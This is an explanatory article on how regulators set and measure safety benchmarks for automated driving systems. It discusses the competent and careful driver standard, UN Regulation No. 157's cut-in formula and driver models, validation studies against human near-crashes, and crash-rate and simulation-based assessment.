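Some safety researchers argue that an ADS should meet several requirements rather than pass a single test. In their view, it should be at least as safe overall as human drivers in comparable conditions, but a good average would not excuse failing the other requirements. The system must not shift harm onto vulnerable people, such as pedestrians, or drive in ways that would count as negligent in a person. No single feature may be unreasonably dangerous. The manufacturer should also follow the industry's own safety standards, partly because its forecast of better average safety is hard to believe otherwise.

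The condition on negligence is perhaps the most persuasive. If a driver runs a red light and injures someone, thirty years without a crash is no defence, and it's unclear why a company should be able to use fleet statistics as one. Consumer Reports raises a related concern about US exemptions from safety standards, warning that using broad findings of "overall safety" in place of enforceable standards could reduce transparency and public accountability.

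A regulator can judge both single situations and totals, as the EU's 2022 regulation already does. When manufacturers set their acceptance criteria, they must take into account accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art, where such information is available.

The tests can conflict. A system might prevent dozens of deaths among car occupants but slightly raise the risk to cyclists. A strict rule against shifting harm would keep the system off the road, so those deaths would not be prevented. If the rule were flexible, a lower average risk could again justify the added risk to cyclists. Adding criteria makes it clearer that someone has to decide how much of one harm to accept to avoid another, but it doesn't make the decision easier.

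Under the 1998 Agreement, countries can add their own conditions and, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes, adopt stricter rules than the global ones. A country that applies Regulation No. 185 has less freedom to do this because of mutual recognition.

### One fleet, judged five ways

An invented example shows how much the verdict on a robotaxi fleet depends on the choice of test. In one city, human drivers are involved in 100 serious injuries per billion kilometres, 70 to people in vehicles and 30 to pedestrians and cyclists. If the earlier ratio between average and attentive drivers holds, attentive drivers would be involved in about 69. The robotaxis are involved in 60, of which 20 are to people in vehicles and 40 to pedestrians and cyclists. Investigators trace 15 of those 40 to the robotaxis' failure to slow down beside a stopped bus, where an attentive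 driver would expect someone to step out. A rival's fleet on the same streets is involved in 45 serious injuries per billion kilometres.

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | 60 injuries against 100 | Pass |
| Careful driver, over the whole fleet | 60 against about 69 | Pass |
| Careful driver, in each situation | Does not slow beside a stopped bus | Fail |
| State of the art | 60 against the rival's 45 | Fail |
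| Unreasonable risk | A known and repeated hazard, but fewer injuries overall | Depends on the assessor |
| Several tests at once | 40 injuries to pedestrians and cyclists against 30 | Fail |

The careful driver appears twice because the result depends on whether an authority considers the total or the bus-stop case. Suppose the company changes the software so that its vehicles slow down beside buses, and this prevents all 15 injuries. The total falls to 45, the same as the rival's, and injuries to pedestrians and cyclists fall to 25. The fleet then passes every numerical comparison in the table. An authority that looked only at the total would have had no reason to ask for the change.

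### A standard without a number

None of this tells a manufacturer in advance how safe a system must be. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained to NHTSA that the driver benchmark has no objective measurement criteria. It argued that the draft neither defined the baseline driver nor specified how a manufacturer should demonstrate equivalence. It also argued that codifying a human benchmark now could add ambiguity, because researchers are still working on one that can be measured. Consumer Reports, which disagrees with the Alliance about much else, considers the hypothetical driver "foundational" as a concept but insufficient without objective criteria. Manufacturers need such criteria to certify their vehicles, and NHTSA needs them to check compliance when safety questions arise.

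Their objection is strongest in the United States because safety standards there must be objective and, as Sidley points out, the draft has no quantitative performance requirements. The firm thinks the US will almost certainly not write the UN text into its regulations.

The Alliance would replace the comparison with performance metrics and acceptance criteria for particular scenarios. These would address its own complaint, but its preferred general standard, "unreasonable risk", would not. Although that standard has a longer record in American law, it has no numerical threshold either.

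European and Asian approval authorities are better placed to use an open-ended standard because they decide before sale. Courts enforce the rule against careless driving in a similar way, but their task is easier because they judge a single past event, while an authority must judge millions of future trips.

The guidance document leaves the standard open. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK proposed text on 31 May 2026 saying that manufacturers should describe how they determine and apply the benchmark, allowing for national differences. They could start from a reference driver, for instance by asking whether that driver would have avoided a given crash, or from behaviour, by asking whether the system drives as a careful person should. A later version, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, calls the driver a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". It lets manufacturers combine several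 approaches, without presuming that any one is better. Manufacturers who use data on a population of drivers must select, process and interpret it appropriately.

The amendment allows this freedom because a motorway lorry and a campus shuttle may need different evidence, and a single prescribed method could be wrong for both. But this leaves the manufacturer to resolve the objection about measurement. A company whose fleet resembles the hypothetical fleet would prefer to compare totals, and an assessor could not reject that method merely because comparing by situation would be more demanding. The assessor would have to show that the company's evidence does not support its claim. Mutual recognition adds a difficulty, because one country may approve a system by comparing it with its own drivers, and other countries then have to accept it on roads where careful driving looks different.

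The amendment is not yet official, because WP.29 has not adopted the guidance document. GRVA submitted a text for WP.29's November session, but the GlobalAutoRegs summary of it lists only broad topics and does not show whether the text includes the new wording on the driver.

A footnote in the EU's 2022 regulation suggested one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative, non-binding criterion for bringing an ADS to market. At an average of 50 km/h, that is one death per 500 million kilometres. Manufacturers could use other metrics and methods if they showed that these led to an absence of unreasonable risk.

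## Can the benchmark be measured

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, was the first rule to define the competent and careful driver in numbers. United Nations treaty records date it to 24 June 2020, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021. It applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original text allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the amended text in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows up to 130 km/h. Few kinds of emergency arise on such roads, so the benchmark should be easiest to measure there.

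### Foreseeable and preventable

Under Regulation No. 157, a system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The no-collision clause in the 2026 rules has no such qualifier. France and Germany's BASt both sent papers to FRAV on foreseeability and preventability.

Whether a collision is foreseeable depends on what happens in traffic. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes using statistics to work out which scenarios a system should expect within its ODD. On any busy motorway, these would include a car cutting in 20 metres ahead but not a light aircraft landing in the lane.

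The regulation uses simulation to judge whether a good driver could have prevented a collision. An engineer runs the scenario with a driver model, a formula for how an attentive person would react. If the model avoids the crash, the collision counts as preventable and the ADS should avoid it too; otherwise, the ADS only has to limit the risk. A model that reacts more slowly therefore makes the test easier for the manufacturer.

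Under the regulation, automated systems are expected to prevent some collisions that a human could not, but it doesn't specify which. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) concludes from the word "preventable" that some risk will remain. The models are only guidance. The regulation sets fixed requirements for a few situations, such as a stationary vehicle in the lane. Elsewhere the standard is the performance of a competent and careful driver, which the models may help to define. According to the review, the comparison could also be based on accident statistics, rule violations or changes in traffic flow.

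### The cut-in formula

One of the fixed requirements concerns a slower car that cuts in. The system must avoid hitting it if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, exceeds

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second this comes to 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 11.8 metres.

The formula describes a vehicle that does nothing for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If *v* is the closing speed, the earlier stopping-distance formula becomes 0.35*v* + *v*²/(2 × 6), which is divided by *v* to give a time. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 3.5 metres during the delay and 8.3 metres during braking. At 20 metres per second, it shrinks by 7 metres and 33.3 metres, so doubling the closing speed more than triples the gap the system needs.

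In the earlier motorway example, which had the same closing speed of 10 metres per second, the hardest cut-in that a system must handle had a gap of between 10 and 25 metres. The formula gives 11.8 metres.

A delay of 0.35 seconds is less demanding than it looks, because the regulation measures the time to collision when the other car's front wheel is already 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The requirement applies only if the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then. The system therefore has at least 1.07 seconds between the first visible movement and the start of braking, which is close to the reaction time of an attentive person. If the car cuts in closer than the formula allows, the system may be unable to avoid the collision, but it must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy.

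### Two models of the same driver

The regulation offers two driver models for cut-ins, sudden braking by the car ahead, and "cut-outs", in which the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle. Both models can only brake, not steer.

The first model comes from Japan and reacts in fixed steps. It treats movement within 0.375 metres of the lane centre as normal wandering. Once a car moves further than that, the model allows 0.4 seconds for recognising the risk and another 0.75 seconds for starting to brake. In a cut-in, it brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

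The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, developed the second, called the fuzzy safety model. It uses fuzzy logic, which rates how unsafe a situation is on a scale from 0 to 1. The model first predicts whether the other car will move into its path. It then compares the gap with the distance it would need if the car ahead braked hard. As the gap shrinks, the model brakes harder, rising gradually to a comfortable 4 metres per second squared, and then to as much as 6 if a collision is imminent. Its reaction time is 0.75 seconds.

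The two models brake at very different distances. Suppose again that the vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second and the other car at 20. Japan's model does not brake until the gap is below 20 metres. The fuzzy model can start braking gently at about 110 metres. At 100 metres, a sideways drift of only 16 centimetres per second is enough to make it brake, assuming ordinary cars in the middle of 3.5-metre lanes. A driver can drift that fast without intending to change lanes.

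### Testing the models against people

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) compared both models with real drivers in emergencies. The researchers found only one earlier assessment, which had used ordinary motorway traffic. They took 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each event, a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver behind braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the movements of both cars from video, then replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision.

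| Result in 38 near-crashes | Human drivers | Japan's model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Braked earlier than the human | – | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the human | – | 27 | 10 |
| Did not brake | – | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

The percentage for Japan's model covers only the 34 events in which it braked. None of the four events in which it failed to brake ended in a collision.

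All three of the model's collisions involved a car moving sideways quickly, because the model's delay before braking is fixed, whereas people react faster when a situation is more urgent. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide leaves the 0.375-metre zone in a 3.5-metre lane. By the time the model can brake, 1.15 seconds later, a car drifting at 0.5 metres per second is 10 centimetres over the line, and one swerving at 1.5 metres per second is 1.25 metres over it.

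Olleja and colleagues conclude that Japan's model seems "neither competent nor careful" and that the fuzzy model may be overly careful. In five events, the fuzzy model braked more than two seconds before the human did, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away. An ADS that only matches Japan's model could crash where ordinary people would not. The fuzzy model brakes at the first slight drift, so if the other car later swerves, it might avoid a crash that a careful human could not. The regulation would then count that crash as preventable and require better than human performance.

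The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because human drivers avoided a crash in every sampled event. A model that was as good as people overall, but in different situations, would have looked worse. This bias probably doesn't explain the poor result of Japan's model, since only three of the 685 events from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes. The model's late braking is also a stronger finding than its three collisions, because it braked late in most of the events.

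The verdict on the fuzzy model is less certain. The researchers had excluded events in which distraction played a part, so the volunteers were attentive, but nobody had established that they were careful. Two-thirds were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed US drivers. Some of them may have braked later than a careful driver would have, in which case the model's early braking is partly justified. The researchers reply that a competent driver would not brake for every small movement in the next lane, which is convincing for a car two lanes away but less so for one about to cut in.

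They suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed, to both models and testing them on crashes as well as near-crashes. They also point to a Waymo model in which the driver reacts when events don't match what the driver expected.

### The scenario matters too

Even a perfect driver model needs a scenario, and any scenario simplifies real traffic. In the regulation's standard cut-in, a car holds a constant speed and moves sideways at a constant rate. De Gelder and Op den Camp, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, examined whether such simplifications change the result in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024).

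They took 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases of a car braking ahead from drone recordings of German motorways, and ran each at ten following distances, from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds. For every case they compared a simulation based on the recorded movements with simplified versions of the same event. They used four driver models, including the two in the regulation and one that brakes as the cut-in formula assumes. They measured agreement with an F1 score, which is 1 if the simplified version fails in exactly the same cases as the recorded one, and 0 if the two have no failures in common.

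The best simplification depended on the type of scenario, the driver model and the definition of failure. In cut-ins, letting the other car speed up or slow down generally improved agreement. Treating the lane change as instantaneous mostly reduced agreement, because the model had less time to react and failed in cases it handled in the recorded traffic. For cars braking ahead, a description similar to the regulation's missed many failures. In cut-outs, one simplification reduced the fuzzy model's score almost to zero.

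The driver models also produced different results. In 4,820 simulations of a car braking ahead, based on the recorded movements, Japan's model had 1,303 collisions and the fuzzy model had 15. These totals are not realistic crash rates, since a careful driver would never follow at 0.2 seconds, which is 6 metres at 108 km/h. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers implemented Japan's model. They describe it as waiting until the time to collision falls below 2 seconds, whereas in the regulation its reaction time starts when the car ahead brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared. If two teams can build different driver models from the same annex, that is also a problem for the benchmark.

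De Gelder and Op den Camp want the regulation to require manufacturers to justify how they simplify their scenarios. Otherwise, a manufacturer could pass by choosing a convenient description of traffic, even if it used the official driver model correctly.

Their 2025 paper, which does not repeat the experiment, describes which collisions a competent driver can prevent as an important research topic. The regulation that depends on the answer dates from five years earlier. In one approach they discuss, expert assessors judge drivers during real trips, and researchers derive acceptable ranges from those judgements. So far, researchers have shown this can work for following distance on motorways. Extending it to other situations, and to the driving cultures of different European countries, would take far more work.

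### Counting crashes instead

A regulator could compare crash rates instead of using driver models. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo did this for the company's driverless cars in 2023, over 7.1 million miles, and again in 2025, over 56.7 million miles. Both times they found fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers. This approach measures harm directly, and nobody has to decide when an imaginary driver would have braked. However, the human figures must come from similar roads and count crashes in the same way.

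The main drawback is that an authority approves a new vehicle type before it has a fleet on the road, so there are no crashes to count. Miles driven with an old version of the software may also be a poor guide to the new one.

Deaths are too rare for even a large fleet to show quickly that it is safer than human drivers. If humans have one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average, an equally dangerous fleet would have a better than even chance of covering 56.7 million miles without a death. That chance would fall to 5% at about 300 million miles. If deaths did occur, showing that the fleet was safer would take even longer.

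Simulation can provide a crash rate earlier. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, at the University of Michigan's Mcity test facility and in simulation. Their first test resembles a driving examination, with 14 scenarios representing 71.5% of crashes in the system's urban ODD. For cut-ins, they graded each case by how hard the vehicle had to brake compared with human drivers in recorded traffic. They excluded cases that required harder braking than any human in the data had managed. This defines "preventable" without a driver model, although the hardest braking in the data is a stricter standard than competent driving.

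Their second test puts the system into simulated city traffic. Dangerous events are so rare there that an ordinary simulation would consist mostly of uneventful driving. The researchers therefore make them more frequent and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. For example, if a certain swerve occurs 1,000 times as often in the simulation as in real traffic, a crash that results from it counts as one-thousandth of a crash. The accuracy of the estimate is limited by the quality of the simulated drivers and the data behind them.

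Autoware.Universe passed six of the 14 scenarios according to the paper's abstract, but eight according to its introduction. It crashed about once every 330 miles, while the researchers put the average human driver at one crash every 330,000 miles. The system also stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts during the test, a problem its developers then fixed.

These results are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, but they show that it is easy to tell when a system falls far below the benchmark. Regulators can reject a car that crashes every 330 miles without settling how quickly a careful driver reacts. The disagreements between driver models matter for systems close to human performance, the ones manufacturers are likely to submit for approval.

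In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues published a revised account of the method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, with the results in a separate second part. They argue that authorities need both tests because set scenarios check basic skills and simulated traffic can expose failures that nobody thought to test for. They also cite research in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is right, a test made up only of emergencies, like the three types in Regulation No. 157, would miss much of the risk.

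### What the public expects

Even an exact measure of the competent and careful driver might not satisfy the public. In a survey by Consumer Reports, 68% of respondents wanted stricter standards for automated vehicles. Liu and colleagues cite another survey, in which only 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in an automated vehicle. A regulator can't determine from either result how much safer than a person a system should be. Someone who distrusts the technology today may also accept it after a few uneventful rides.

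Op den Camp and de Gelder propose estimating the expected harm across all the scenarios in a system's ODD. They report that road authorities want results that experts find unambiguous and that politicians and the general public can understand. Most people could understand an estimate of harm more easily than a fuzzy safety score. But before a vehicle is on sale, the estimate has to come from simulations, so an authority would still have to persuade the public that the simulated traffic was realistic.
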